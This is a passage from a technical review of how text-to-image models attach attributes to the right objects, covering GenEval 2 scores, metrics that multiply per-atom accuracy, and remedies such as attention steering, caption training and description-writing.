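| Qwen-Image | 99% | 86% | 70% | 60% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99% | 91% | 70% | 70% | 87% |

The newer models almost never leave out an object. Their main weaknesses are counts and relations, so binding is no longer the largest problem on prompts like these. But Kamath and colleagues report, without giving a number, that many of the attribute errors occurred because the model mixed up the attributes a prompt gave to different objects.

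Prompt wording also matters. When GPT-4o expanded the prompts into detailed descriptions of up to about 110 words, the share of FLUX.1-dev's pictures with every atom right rose from 15.3% to 29.5%, while Gemini's rose only from 31.0% to 32.3%. The expanded prompts specified the same objects, attributes and relations, so FLUX.1-dev must have been able to draw many scenes that it failed to produce from the short prompts.

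### Soft-TIFA

Having people check each atom is expensive, so GenEval 2 also has an automatic score called Soft-TIFA. TIFA counts correct answers, while Soft-TIFA uses the probability that the vision language model assigns to each correct answer, which accounts for the model's uncertainty. The questions come from the same templates as the prompts, with one question for each atom, so they cover every requirement.

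If the probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, there are two ways to average them:

arithmetic mean = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n

geometric mean = (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

FLUX.1-dev's picture for "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" had the wrong number of bicycles and the wrong number of cows. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, gave each of these two counts a score of less than one in a million and each of the other five atoms about 0.99. The arithmetic mean of the seven scores is 0.71, because five of the atoms are right. The geometric mean is 0.01, because multiplying by a number close to zero brings the product close to zero. This is why the geometric mean tracks whether a picture satisfies the whole prompt, while the arithmetic mean tracks how many individual atoms it gets right.

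Kamath and colleagues measured how often each method scored a randomly chosen correct picture above a randomly chosen incorrect one. The geometric mean did so 94.5% of the time, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%.

But a model's geometric mean can be higher than the percentage of prompts it gets right. If the judge gives 0.1 to one atom and 0.99 to six others, the geometric mean is still 0.71, although a person would probably fail the picture. All eight models scored higher on the geometric mean than people's verdicts justify. Gemini scored 44.6, but people found every atom right in only 31.0% of its pictures. The judge also scores verbs too low, giving the four leading models an average of 31.4 where people gave them 65.0.

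### Comparing the scores with multiplication

The human scores are better for testing pⁿ. GenEval 2 has equal numbers of prompts at each length, so the prediction for a model is the average of p³ through p¹⁰, where p is the model's accuracy on single atoms.

| Model | Single atoms right | Whole prompts, predicted | Whole prompts, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
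| Stable Diffusion XL | 45.3% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 64.5% | 9.2% | 14.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0% | 10.9% | 15.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 67.8% | 11.6% | 14.3% |
| Bagel | 71.7% | 15.1% | 16.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0% | 30.5% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 35.8% | 31.0% |

(The 35.8% predicted for Gemini happens to equal the best human score on the benchmark, which Qwen-Image achieved with expanded prompts.)

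Multiplication predicts the results fairly closely for most of the models. Six did somewhat better than predicted, and the two strongest did somewhat worse. Interference could explain why those two fell short, but the formula makes two assumptions that are certainly false and that bias its predictions in opposite directions.

One assumption behind the prediction is that errors are independent. But a model that leaves out the cows will usually also fail on their number, material and position. Its errors cluster in a few bad pictures, leaving more pictures with no errors. In the extreme case, where the atoms in a picture always succeed or fail together, FLUX.1-dev would get 67% of whole prompts right. Weaker models leave out more objects, which may be why they beat the prediction.

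The formula also treats all atoms as equally hard. For a given average, a product is largest when its factors are equal, so a mixture of easy and hard atoms lowers the chance of getting them all right. The prompt about bicycles and cows has two objects, two attributes, two counts and a position. Using Gemini's accuracy for each kind of atom, the chance of getting everything right is

0.990² × 0.914² × 0.701² × 0.702 ≈ 28%

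With the overall average, it is 0.844⁷ ≈ 31%. This explains part of Gemini's shortfall without any interference.

The results for each length are more informative than the totals. Each cell below gives the predicted and then the actual percentage of prompts with every atom right.

| Atoms | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Qwen-Image | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 → 58 | 55 → 58 | 30 → 48 |
| 4 | 51 → 58 | 45 → 46 | 20 → 28 |
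| 5 | 43 → 42 | 37 → 40 | 14 → 16 |
| 6 | 36 → 36 | 30 → 34 | 9 → 26 |
| 7 | 31 → 18 | 25 → 10 | 6 → 4 |
| 8 | 26 → 20 | 20 → 20 | 4 → 0 |
| 9 | 22 → 12 | 17 → 4 | 3 → 0 |
| 10 | 18 → 4 | 14 → 2 | 2 → 0 |

For prompts of up to six atoms, Gemini did about as well as multiplication predicts. For prompts of seven or more atoms, it got only 13.5% right, while the formula predicts 24%. The percentage for each prompt length comes from only 50 pictures, so it could easily be off by 6 points or more. But the 13.5% covers 200 pictures from the four longest lengths, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Qwen-Image got 9% of the prompts of seven or more atoms right, compared with a prediction of 19%.

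The most natural explanation is that single atoms become harder in long prompts. To match its scores, Gemini's p would have to be about 0.84 at six atoms and 0.72 at ten, though the second figure is based on only two correct pictures. Longer prompts don't seem to contain a much larger share of the harder kinds of atom. For the prompt about flamingos, sheep and croissants, Gemini's accuracy on each kind of atom predicts a 22% chance of success, well above the 4% it achieved at that length.

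This is evidence of interference in a broad sense, but not of binding errors in particular. A prompt with ten atoms usually puts three kinds of object, often several of each, in one picture. The objects get smaller and overlap more, which makes them harder to draw and for people to check. To separate binding from crowding, researchers could compare prompts with the same number of objects but different numbers of distinct attributes.

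The comparison could also understate interference. The 84.4% comes from prompts that combined several requirements, so it already reflects any interference between them. A stricter test would measure each requirement alone and multiply the results. The two-colour prompts in the first GenEval come close to this, and all four models scored well below the prediction on them.

### The claim that multiplication is too optimistic

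Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, make a stronger claim. Their survey covers negation ("no flowers"), counting and spatial relations, and argues that models do consistently worse on combinations than multiplication predicts. They define a ratio

ρ = (actual chance of meeting all the requirements) / (product of the separate chances)

where ρ = 1 means that the requirements don't affect one another and a smaller ρ means that they interfere.

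The survey contains no new measurements of ρ. It supports the general claim by citing the paper that introduced T2I-CompBench. In its one numerical example, which is hypothetical, a model succeeds at each of three skills 70% of the time. Multiplying those rates would predict a 34.3% chance of succeeding at all three, and a ρ of about 0.58 would lower that to 20%. A reader could easily mistake the 0.58 for a finding.

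On the human scores for GenEval 2, ρ is 0.87 for Gemini, 0.88 for Qwen-Image and 1.40 for FLUX.1-dev, so the claim doesn't hold as a general rule. The claim fits prompts with seven or more atoms much better, where ρ is 0.56, 0.47 and 0.27. These values are only rough estimates of the ratio, because p comes from mixed prompts rather than separate tests of each skill. GenEval 2 also has no prompts with negation, which may be where combinations fail most.

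The survey also gives a theoretical reason. Deciding whether a set of spatial constraints can be satisfied is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. This explains little about failures on ordinary prompts. It is easy to work out how to arrange four bicycles in front of three cows, so a model that fails to draw them isn't failing because the search problem is hard.

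Vatsa and colleagues also conclude that "simple scaling" can't close the gap. They write that larger models gain a little on single skills but fail just as badly on combinations, citing the technical papers for Stable Diffusion 3 and DALL-E 3 without giving figures. But scores on whole prompts have risen from 2.5% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) to 31.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025). These models differ in training data and design as well as size, so the improvement doesn't show that scale alone works. It does show that progress on single requirements carries over to whole prompts, roughly as we'd expect from multiplication. The nearest thing to a size comparison is between Stable Diffusion 3 medium and 3.5 large, which scored 14.0% and 14.3%. This mildly supports the survey's conclusion, but the two are also different versions.

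Its argument about training data is more convincing. By the survey's figures, only about 0.4% of the captions in COCO and 0.6% of those in LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, contain an explicit negation, so a model has few chances to learn from such captions.

### Adding concepts one at a time

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) report similar evidence about training data in *ConceptMix*, an earlier benchmark. They had GPT-4o identify which of eight categories, such as objects, colours and spatial relations, each of 1,000 LAION captions mentioned. The 882 captions that mentioned an object covered 2.75 categories on average and six at most. Colours appeared in 476 captions, shapes in 24 and spatial relations in 20. Models of the time were also good at colours and poor at shapes and spatial relations, which fits the idea that they learn what the captions describe. This is only a correlation,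 though, and some of these properties may be harder to draw however many examples a model has seen.

ConceptMix builds its prompts by choosing one object and adding k more concepts at random. GPT-4o turns the list into a natural sentence, rejects impossible combinations such as a triangular person, and later answers one yes-or-no question about the picture for each concept. A picture gets full marks only if all k + 1 answers are yes. A second score is the fraction of concepts that are right. The two scores correspond to prompt-level and atom-level accuracy in GenEval 2.

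Wu and colleagues tested eight models with 300 prompts at each k from 1 to 7, where k is the number of concepts added to the prompt. Full-mark scores, the share of images that met every requirement, fell for every model as k rose. At k = 3, Stable Diffusion 1.4 was near zero and most of the others were below 25%, falling below 10% at k = 4. DALL-E 3, the best of them, began to do poorly around k = 5. With a single added concept, it was perfect on colours but scored only 0.75 on numbers and 0.61 on spatial relations. Multiplying scores like these already gives a steep decline, so the fall in full-mark scores isn't separate evidence that the concepts interfere with one another.

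People find long prompts hard to judge too. In about 9% of cases, an annotator's overall verdict on a picture contradicted their own answers about its individual concepts. At k = 7, annotators gave DALL-E 3 much higher full-mark scores than GPT-4o did, and Wu and colleagues suspect the annotators overlooked details. This is a good reason to have people check each atom separately, as in GenEval 2, instead of asking them whether the whole picture matches the prompt.

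### Adding objects

If requirements were independent, a model would get a smaller share of prompts entirely right as prompts got longer, but its average accuracy per object would stay the same. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the average per object, so compounding should not affect its results. It tested six commercial models on about 5,000 simple prompts with up to 15 objects, plus 250 harder prompts written by people.

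Their program finds each object with a detector, crops the picture to that object, and prompts Gemini 2.5 Flash with an open question such as "What color is the dress?" A language model then rates, from 0 to 1, how closely the answer matches the requested attribute. The table gives the average across the six models.

| Objects in the prompt | Colour | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
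| 2 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 3–5 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 6–10 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| More than 10 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

All three scores fall, which suggests that extra objects make each attribute harder to get right. The models also differ more as the number of objects grows. On colour, Seedream 3.0's score falls only from 0.63 to 0.52, while Imagen 3.0's falls from 0.59 to 0.25.

However, the models lost more than a third of the available marks for colour even on one-object prompts, and adding a second object lowered the score by only another 0.03. These scores therefore can't be measuring binding alone. The models must be better at drawing a single coloured object than the scores suggest, since Stable Diffusion 2.1 did so 85% of the time on the original GenEval.

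Much of the loss probably comes from the scoring. Any object that the detector fails to find gets zero, even if it is in the picture, and small objects in crowded scenes are easy to miss. Pramanik and colleagues checked 24,012 of the detector's boxes and found 96.6% of the results correct, but this check couldn't reveal objects that the detector had missed. People scored GPT Image 1 at 0.97 for colour, while the program scored it at 0.59. Across 500 pictures, the correlation between the program's scores and people's average ratings was only 0.22, or 0.10 if the averages weren't rounded. The decline with more objects may be real, but we can't tell from these numbers how much of it comes from models giving attributes to the wrong object.

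### GenEval 2 scores in 2026

The newest GenEval 2 scores are automatic, and comparing them takes care because papers report different averages under the benchmark's name. In September, *CAST* (2026) gave overall scores of 83.2 for FLUX.2-dev and 78.0 for Qwen-Image-2512. In the same month, *UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen-Image-2512 a score of about 33. The figure of 33 is the geometric mean and the *CAST* scores are evidently averages over atoms, so both papers can be right about the same model. The marking method also matters on *GenOlympiad*, where Nano Banana Pro scores 23.9 under strict marking and 40.0 under relaxed marking.

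On the geometric mean, *EvoGen-Harness* (2026) reported these scores in October:

| Model | Geometric mean |
|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 21.2 |
| Z-Image | 30.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 34.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 44.6 |

Small differences between such scores mean little. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that with one picture per prompt, random variation has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2 klein. The UniEvo-VL training method raised Qwen-Image-2512 from about 33 to 35.5, a gain of about 2.5 points, which is not much larger than this random variation.

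The same method raised the newer Qwen-Image-2.1 from 13.3 to 40.4, and to 50.3 when the model could also revise each picture once. These gains are far too large to be noise, and they appeared in all three training runs. But the newer model started oddly far below its predecessor. It may have been running with settings that didn't suit it, in which case some of the gain only made up for those settings.

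The highest scores came from systems built around an image model. *EvoGen-Harness* left FLUX.1-dev unchanged but added other models to interpret the prompt, check the picture and revise it. This raised the geometric mean from 21.2 to 70.9, with an average of only 1.4 pictures per prompt. The system reached 75.9 with Qwen-Image. Most of the improvement for FLUX.1-dev was in counts, which rose from 53% to 91%, and attributes, from 67% to 95%. Relations remained much weaker, at 64% for positions and 39% for verbs, although the judge's strictness probably accounts for some of the verb failures.

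## Remedies that change attention, text encoders or training

The best systems on GenEval 2 get more pictures right by checking and revising them. Researchers have also tried to make the image model attach attributes to the right objects in the first place, by adjusting its attention during generation, changing its text encoder or whole design, or training it on tasks that depend on that pairing.

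### Steering attention

The earliest fixes intervened during generation without changing the model's weights. To prevent mixing in the text encoder, Structured Diffusion (2022) parses the prompt, picks out phrases such as "a red apple" and "a blue cup", and encodes each one separately, so "cup" can't pick up "red". Attend-and-Excite (2023) addresses omitted objects by finding the requested noun with the weakest attention map and adjusting the unfinished image until some part of it attends strongly to that noun.

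Unlike those two methods, SynGen, which Rassin and colleagues introduced in 2023, directly stops the attention map for "red" from covering the cup. It uses a parser to find each noun and its modifiers, then applies a loss that rewards overlap between the maps of a noun and its modifier and penalises overlap between those maps and the maps of other words.

To compare two maps A and B, SynGen scales each so that its weights add up to 1, then calculates

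dist(A, B) = ½ Σ A log(A/B) + ½ Σ B log(B/A)

where the sums run over the patches of the image. The distance is 0 for identical maps and grows as they separate. The loss has two parts, L = L_pos + L_neg. The first adds up the distances between modifiers and their own nouns. The second subtracts the average distance between each such pair and the words outside it. For "a red apple and a blue cup", leaving out "a" and "and", the two parts are

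L_pos = dist(red, apple) + dist(blue, cup)

L_neg = −½ [dist(red, blue) + dist(red, cup) + dist(apple, blue) + dist(apple, cup)]

Suppose the image has only two patches, with the apple on the left and the cup on the right. The map for "apple" is (0.9, 0.1) and the map for "cup" is (0.1, 0.9). The table shows the loss for three outcomes.

| Outcome | Map for "red" | Map for "blue" | L_pos | L_neg | Loss |
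|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0 | −3.52 | −3.52 |
| Red leaks | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.44 | −2.20 | −1.76 |
| Colours swap | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) | 3.52 | −1.76 | 1.76 |

SynGen lowers the loss by changing the unfinished image z:

z′ = z − α∇L

Here ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α sets the size of the change. The method makes this change in the first 25 of 50 denoising steps. Intervening in fewer steps left binding errors in place, and intervening in all 50 often blurred the picture.

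Both parts of the loss are necessary. L_pos alone is also 0 if all four words attend to the same place, and L_neg alone keeps "red" away from the cup without drawing it to the apple. When raters compared versions of SynGen on 100 prompts, they preferred the one with both parts for 27 prompts and each version with only one part for at most 3. Most of the other prompts had no clear winner.

Human raters also counted errors on simple two-object prompts and on natural captions and their swapped versions. All the methods used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each cell gives the result for simple prompts, then for captions.

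| Method | Attributes on the right object | Attributes on a wrong object | Missing objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59%, 53% | 69%, 27% | 21%, 37% |
| Structured Diffusion | 56%, 51% | 68%, 30% | 21%, 35% |
| Attend-and-Excite | 82%, 56% | 64%, 26% | 1%, 33% |
| SynGen | 95%, 64% | 24%, 14% | 3%, 34% |

Structured Diffusion made almost no difference. Attend-and-Excite restored nearly all the missing objects on simple prompts, but attributes still appeared on the wrong objects almost as often as before. SynGen cut those errors by about two thirds on simple prompts and by half on captions, though a third of the objects in the captions were still missing from the images. SynGen took 9.8 seconds per image instead of 4, and it can't help when the parser parses the prompt incorrectly.

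### The same fixes on newer models

*VSC* (Do, Nam and colleagues, 2025) tests several of these methods on later versions of Stable Diffusion. The paper's own method, also called VSC, first generates a separate image of each object and then uses those images as references. The table shows colour scores on T2I-CompBench, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
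|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Attend-and-Excite | not listed | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| SynGen | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| VSC | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

SynGen's gain shrinks from 0.26 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.21 on version 2.1 and 0.06 on version 3.5. Newer models leave less to fix, but SynGen also closes a smaller share of the remaining gap, about 25% on version 3.5 compared with 41% on version 1.4. One possible reason is that Rassin and colleagues designed it for cross-attention, while version 3.5 uses joint attention. Switching from version 2.1 to an unmodified version 3.5 also improved results more than applying any of these fixes to version 2.1.

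Long prompts remain a problem. With SynGen, Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.81 on prompts with three attribute-object pairs, 0.57 with four and 0.18 with five. VSC fell almost as far, to 0.25. Scores should fall somewhat as pairs are added, because the benchmark multiplies the judge's confidence in each pair. But SynGen's 0.81 for three pairs is equivalent to about 0.93 per pair, which would give 0.70 for five. Either SynGen or the judge must be less reliable in crowded scenes.

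In *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduce AnchorSteer, which corrects mistakes as they appear. It starts from noise that already contains a rough version of the scene, made by adjusting an image until CLIP scores it as matching the prompt. At each denoising step, a vision language model lists what is missing from a preview of the finished picture and what doesn't belong in it. The image model then goes back a step and repeats it, steering towards the missing content and away from the rest of the list. Given a prompt for a horse and a giraffe, Stable Diffusion XL generated two giraffes, and AnchorSteer replaced one with a horse.

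On GenEval, AnchorSteer raised Stable Diffusion XL's accuracy on counting from 30% to 53%. Accuracy on two-colour prompts rose only from 21% to 24%, the same as with Attend-and-Excite. The new starting noise produced all of the colour gain, and the step-by-step checking alone lowered accuracy slightly. CLIP is poor at matching attributes to objects, so the noise probably helped mainly by getting both objects into the picture. On HunyuanDiT, a diffusion transformer, accuracy on two-colour prompts rose from 39% to 48%. The method is slow, taking 68.5 seconds per image on Stable Diffusion XL compared with 3.7 for ordinary generation.

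### New encoders and generators

It is hard to tell which change gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 its better starting point. Between versions 2.1 and 3.5, its developers added a T5 text encoder alongside CLIP, replaced the U-Net with a transformer that uses joint attention, and changed the model's size and training data.

Comparisons between released models have the same problem. In *Infinity and Beyond*, Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including two sizes of Infinity, an autoregressive model that first predicts a coarse version of the whole picture and then adds detail at successively finer scales.

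| Model | Parameters | Text encoder | Generator | Two-colour prompts on GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 0.6 billion | T5 | Diffusion transformer | 9% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3.5 billion | CLIP | Diffusion U-Net | 21% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | CLIP and T5 | Diffusion transformer | 47% |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 12 billion | CLIP and T5 | Diffusion transformer | 51% |
| Infinity-2B | 2 billion | T5 | Scale by scale | 59% |
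| Infinity-8B | 8 billion | T5 | Scale by scale | 77% |

PixArt-α came last despite using T5, so a better text encoder isn't enough, although PixArt-α is also by far the smallest model. The two Infinity models share an encoder and design, so the larger one's better result suggests that size helps. But Infinity-2B beat FLUX.1 with a sixth of the parameters, so size can't be the only factor. The researchers suggest that generating an image scale by scale helps because each stage can build on the overall structure already in place. They can't test this with their comparison because the models also had different training data.

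Infinity's lead also reverses the 2024 result in which Stable Diffusion beat the token-by-token model LlamaGen, so neither diffusion nor autoregressive models seem to have a permanent advantage at binding.

Some newer generators use a language model as their text encoder. FLUX.2 klein, which uses Qwen3-4B, got 59% of two-colour prompts right when Khan and colleagues tested it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which uses CLIP and T5, got 54% in the same tests. The two models also differ in size and training data, so the 5-point difference may not come from the encoder at all.

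Better-controlled evidence comes from small models trained from scratch, where changing the image network made much more difference than changing the text encoder, at least on simple synthetic pictures. In the experiment with red and blue shapes, changing the text encoder moved the pairing score by less than 10 points, while Spingarn and colleagues' transformer scored more than twice as high as their U-Net with the same encoder.

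### Training on altered captions

The obvious remedy for CLIP's weakness at pairing attributes with objects is to train it to reject captions in which the attributes are swapped. On real photographs, this helped only slightly more than a linear map did. An image generator may not learn to draw the right pairing from the same training.

UniMore, the training method that Bai and colleagues tested on BAGEL, provides some evidence because BAGEL both reads and draws. In one part of the training, the model sees a picture and learns to prefer its real caption to altered ones, for example with red changed to blue. If ℓ is the model's average loss per token on a caption, each altered caption adds the penalty

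max(0, 0.2 + ℓ(real) − ℓ(altered))

If the loss is 1.5 on the real caption and 1.6 on the altered one, the penalty is 0.1. It falls to zero once the altered caption's loss reaches 1.7.

In the other part, the model learns to draw a single object cropped from a photograph, given only the phrase that describes it. The phrase "red apple" is therefore paired with a picture that shows very little besides a red apple. The researchers trained a separate copy of BAGEL on each part and added both sets of changes to the original model.

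The combined model got both colours right in 248 of 400 images, up from 215. Among images that contained both objects, the share with a wrong colour fell from 39% to 24%. These figures imply that fewer images contained both objects, about 325 compared with 354 before. UniMore therefore improved colours more than the total suggests, but it left out objects more often, or at least made them harder for GenEval's detector to find.

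Learning to reject altered captions also improved two-colour pictures by itself, but it didn't raise BAGEL's scores on two broader tests of generation. In the combined model, the researchers gave the caption training a weight of only 0.02, compared with 1 for the drawing training. When they raised it to 0.2, the score on a set of GenEval prompts fell from 75 to 64, so changes that help a model read pictures can evidently interfere with drawing them.

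### Training on scores and critiques

Developers can also reward a model for pictures that pass a test. T2I-CompBench introduced an early method, GORS, which trains a model on its own best pictures and gives the highest-scoring ones more weight. It raised Stable Diffusion 2's colour score from 0.51 to 0.66, according to figures that Khan and colleagues quote.

Flow-GRPO (2025) applies reinforcement learning, with a benchmark's grading program as one possible source of reward. The model draws a group of pictures from one prompt, and training makes the steps behind the better ones more likely. The signal for a picture with reward r is

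(r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group)

If two of eight pictures pass and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, each passing picture has a signal of 1.73 and each failing one has a signal of −0.58. If all eight fail, there is no signal, so the method works only if the model already succeeds occasionally.

Training on a reward can't correct errors that the grader doesn't check. GenEval's program ignores the background, so a model that turns the tablecloth red gets the same reward as one that doesn't. The model may also learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. This seems to explain little of the gain for GORS, since Do and colleagues list a colour score of 0.64 for a variant rewarded by models other than the benchmark's own scorers.

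A written critique can give more specific feedback than a score. In Wu and colleagues' UniEvo-VL, a vision language model finds the mistakes in a picture and rewrites the prompt to emphasise what went wrong. A copy of the image generator receives the new prompt, and the original is trained to match the copy's predictions using only the old prompt. Using Qwen's own vision language model as the critic raised Qwen-Image-2512's GenEval score from 0.747 to 0.808, and using the stronger GPT-5.6-Luna raised it to 0.882. These scores cover six tasks, so they don't show how much of the improvement was in binding. Wu and colleagues also trained separately for each benchmark, and scores fell by 1 to 4 points out of 100 on prompts that the model already handled well.

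### Learning to describe the picture

*Draw and Tell* (November 2026) trains a generator to write a description of each picture while drawing it. Khan and colleagues used 114,700 images, each described by a vision language model that listed the objects with their colours, numbers and positions. During training, the generator removes noise from the picture and from vectors that represent the description, and a small language-model layer turns those vectors into words.

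The model can use the prompt and the unfinished picture when it writes the description, but it can't use the description when it generates the picture. Users can therefore turn off the description after training without changing the picture. Any benefit must come from training the model to write descriptions, which changed weights it also uses to generate pictures.

The control models were trained on the same images, in the same order and with the same noise, but without descriptions. The table shows accuracy on GenEval's two-colour prompts.

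| Model | Before training | Control | Draw and Tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 53.8% | 62.3% | 67.0% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 59.0% | 63.5% | 68.8% |

Much of the improvement came from ordinary training on the new images, and the descriptions added about 5 points. To see which errors had changed, the researchers examined the rejected picture in each case where GenEval accepted a picture from only one of the two trained models. They counted an error as leakage when one object had the colour meant for the other.

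| Rejected pictures | Total | With leakage | Share with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, control | 47 | 13 | 28% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, Draw and Tell | 28 | 6 | 21% |
| FLUX.2 klein, control | 47 | 17 | 36% |
| FLUX.2 klein, Draw and Tell | 26 | 8 | 31% |

The number of leaks roughly halved on both models, but other failures fell almost as much. Descriptions therefore seem to have made two-colour prompts easier in general, with at most a small extra effect on leakage. The counts also leave out every prompt where both models failed. When Claude Opus 5.5 compared the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it chose Draw and Tell's mainly for having less leakage more often than it chose the control's for that reason. This was not the case on FLUX.2.

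The size of the gain is uncertain too. Across three training runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5, Draw and Tell averaged 65.0% on two-colour prompts, compared with 63.1% for the control, and was ahead in two of the three. Its lead on GenEval as a whole was 0.9 points in the main run and only 0.4 and 0.1 in the others. The lead on two-colour prompts was larger in a test with a different set of images and descriptions, at 61.5% against 54.3%.

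Khan and colleagues argue that writing the description matters, not just having it. Adding the descriptions to the training prompts gave only 63.0% on two-colour prompts. Training the model's internal vectors to match the description gave 61 to 64% in most versions. One version reached 68.3%, slightly above Draw and Tell, but did worse on other tasks. When the researchers trained all the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones, the control scored 66.3% and Draw and Tell 65.3%. Writing the description may be a good way to teach binding, but other methods can also work.

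### Why a description penalises a hedged colour

Suppose the model has to draw a red apple, but its internal state gives red a probability of only p and blue the rest. Image generators usually learn by minimising a squared error, and the best prediction under that loss is an average:

p × red + (1 − p) × blue

At p = 0.5, this is a purple apple. Khan and colleagues show that the extra loss from leaving the colour unsettled is proportional to

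p(1 − p)‖Δ‖²

where Δ is the difference between the picture with a red apple and the picture with a blue one. Only the apple's pixels differ, so a small apple contributes very little to the loss.

A description can't average the two words. It has to say "red" or "blue", and the expected loss on that word is at least

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The word loss is the same for a large apple and a small one. It also falls more slowly than the pixel loss as the model becomes more certain. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the word loss falls by a factor of 12 and the pixel loss by a factor of 25. The description therefore still pushes the model towards a definite colour when the pixel loss has nearly stopped doing so.

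This pressure is strongest at the noisiest steps. At later steps, the partly finished description reveals the colour, so the model can predict the word without using the picture. In FLUX.1, the prompt also influences the image most at the noisiest steps.

The argument assumes ideal predictors and predicts only the direction of the effect, not its size. It also suggests that descriptions shouldn't help the model colour the whole object, because a phrase like "a red apple" doesn't specify how much of the apple's surface should be red. When the judge preferred the control's pictures, the main reason was often that the colour covered more of the object. This was less often the main reason when it preferred Draw and Tell's.

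### Transfer to new combinations

A model trained on pairings of attributes and objects might learn only those pairings, or only what the benchmark tests. This may be true of VSC, which Do and colleagues trained on synthetic pictures made from T2I-CompBench's training prompts, keeping only the best-scoring pictures, and then tested on the same benchmark. Some of its lead over SynGen may come from familiarity with the benchmark.

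Khan and colleagues searched their training texts for GenEval's 100 two-colour prompts and found no text that contained both of a prompt's colour-object phrases. The model must therefore have learned something it could use in new scenes. But the individual phrases may not have been new to it, because a text with only "red umbrella" wouldn't have counted as a match, and the original model had already trained on many other captions.

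The gains also carried over poorly to attributes other than colour. The descriptions gave colours 99% of the time. On T2I-CompBench, Stable Diffusion 3.5's colour score rose from 78.3 to 82.1 out of 100, but texture rose only from 70.9 to 71.6 and shape from 57.4 to 57.8. On FLUX.2, the shape score fell by about a point. If the models had learned a general way to attach attributes to objects, we'd expect larger gains in texture and shape, unless their main difficulty is drawing the shapes and textures at all.

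Training can also damage other abilities. FLUX.2's accuracy at placing objects fell from 51.5% to 42.5% in the control, and descriptions raised it only to 45.3%. Campbell and colleagues predicted a more fundamental harm, the loss of shared codes such as a single code for red. The drop in placement accuracy isn't evidence of that harm. Testing for it would require comparing a model's codes before and after training, or leaving some colour-object pairs out of training and checking whether the model can still draw them.

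Earlier experiments that left some combinations out of training had mixed results. CLIP still struggled with new combinations after Pearson and colleagues trained it on coloured shapes, while Uselis and colleagues' small encoders handled new objects almost perfectly once they had trained on 40% of the possible objects. Training on pairs therefore doesn't have to harm generalisation, but it may need to cover a large share of the possible combinations. Real images have far more possible combinations than those synthetic scenes, and nobody knows what share an image generator would need to train on.

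## Remedies that treat objects one at a time or write the structure out

A model can swap the colours of a red apple and a blue cup only if it represents the two objects together. If the apple has its own vector, region of the picture or line of text, "red" can be kept with it, and no later step has to work out which object the colour belongs to. People get a similar benefit from attending to one object at a time, and this may also be why splitting the picture helped GPT-4V in the analogy tests.

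### Pointing

A vision language model can separate objects by taking them in turn. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to write down where each object was before describing it. Asked whether a picture of blue and grey letters contained a grey F, the model would write something like this:

- x 4.3, y 16.4: T, grey
- x 4.3, y 30.1: F, grey
- True

The coordinates are just more text, so writing them doesn't guarantee that the model attends to that spot. The researchers checked this in Molmo-7B, an open model already trained to point. As Molmo wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention was concentrated on one object, and the centre of that attention matched the coordinates best in layer 19. Replacing the attention map for one object with the map for another made the model more likely to write the other object's coordinates. This effect also peaked in layer 19, where a small set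 of attention heads was responsible for it. Qwen2.5-VL has similar "search heads". Blocking even a few of them from attending to the image lowered its accuracy substantially, while blocking randomly chosen heads didn't.

Molmo also keeps track of where it has been as it goes through the objects in a fixed order. When the researchers gave it the attention map of a later object, it continued from that object and skipped the ones in between. When they gave it the map of an earlier object, it returned to where it had been in the sequence instead of starting again from the earlier object.

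When Qwen2.5-VL learned to answer search questions immediately, it did worse on pictures with several targets. A copy trained to point, using 2,000 pictures of 50 letters with at most one target each, didn't have this problem. It was also nearly perfect on new pictures with one target, even though the targets were combinations of colour and letter that had never been targets in training.

The results for counting were similar. After training on pictures of 6 to 10 objects, the copy that answered immediately fell to 0% on larger numbers, while the pointing copy generalised well to pictures of 11 to 15. This is partly because the immediate answers in training never went above 10, whereas the pointing copy numbers the objects as it lists them and can read the total off the last entry. But numbering doesn't explain the whole gap, because the model did worse when the researchers kept the numbers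 and replaced the coordinates with dots. It also did worse when each description came before the coordinates, which suggests that finding the object first helps the model describe it.

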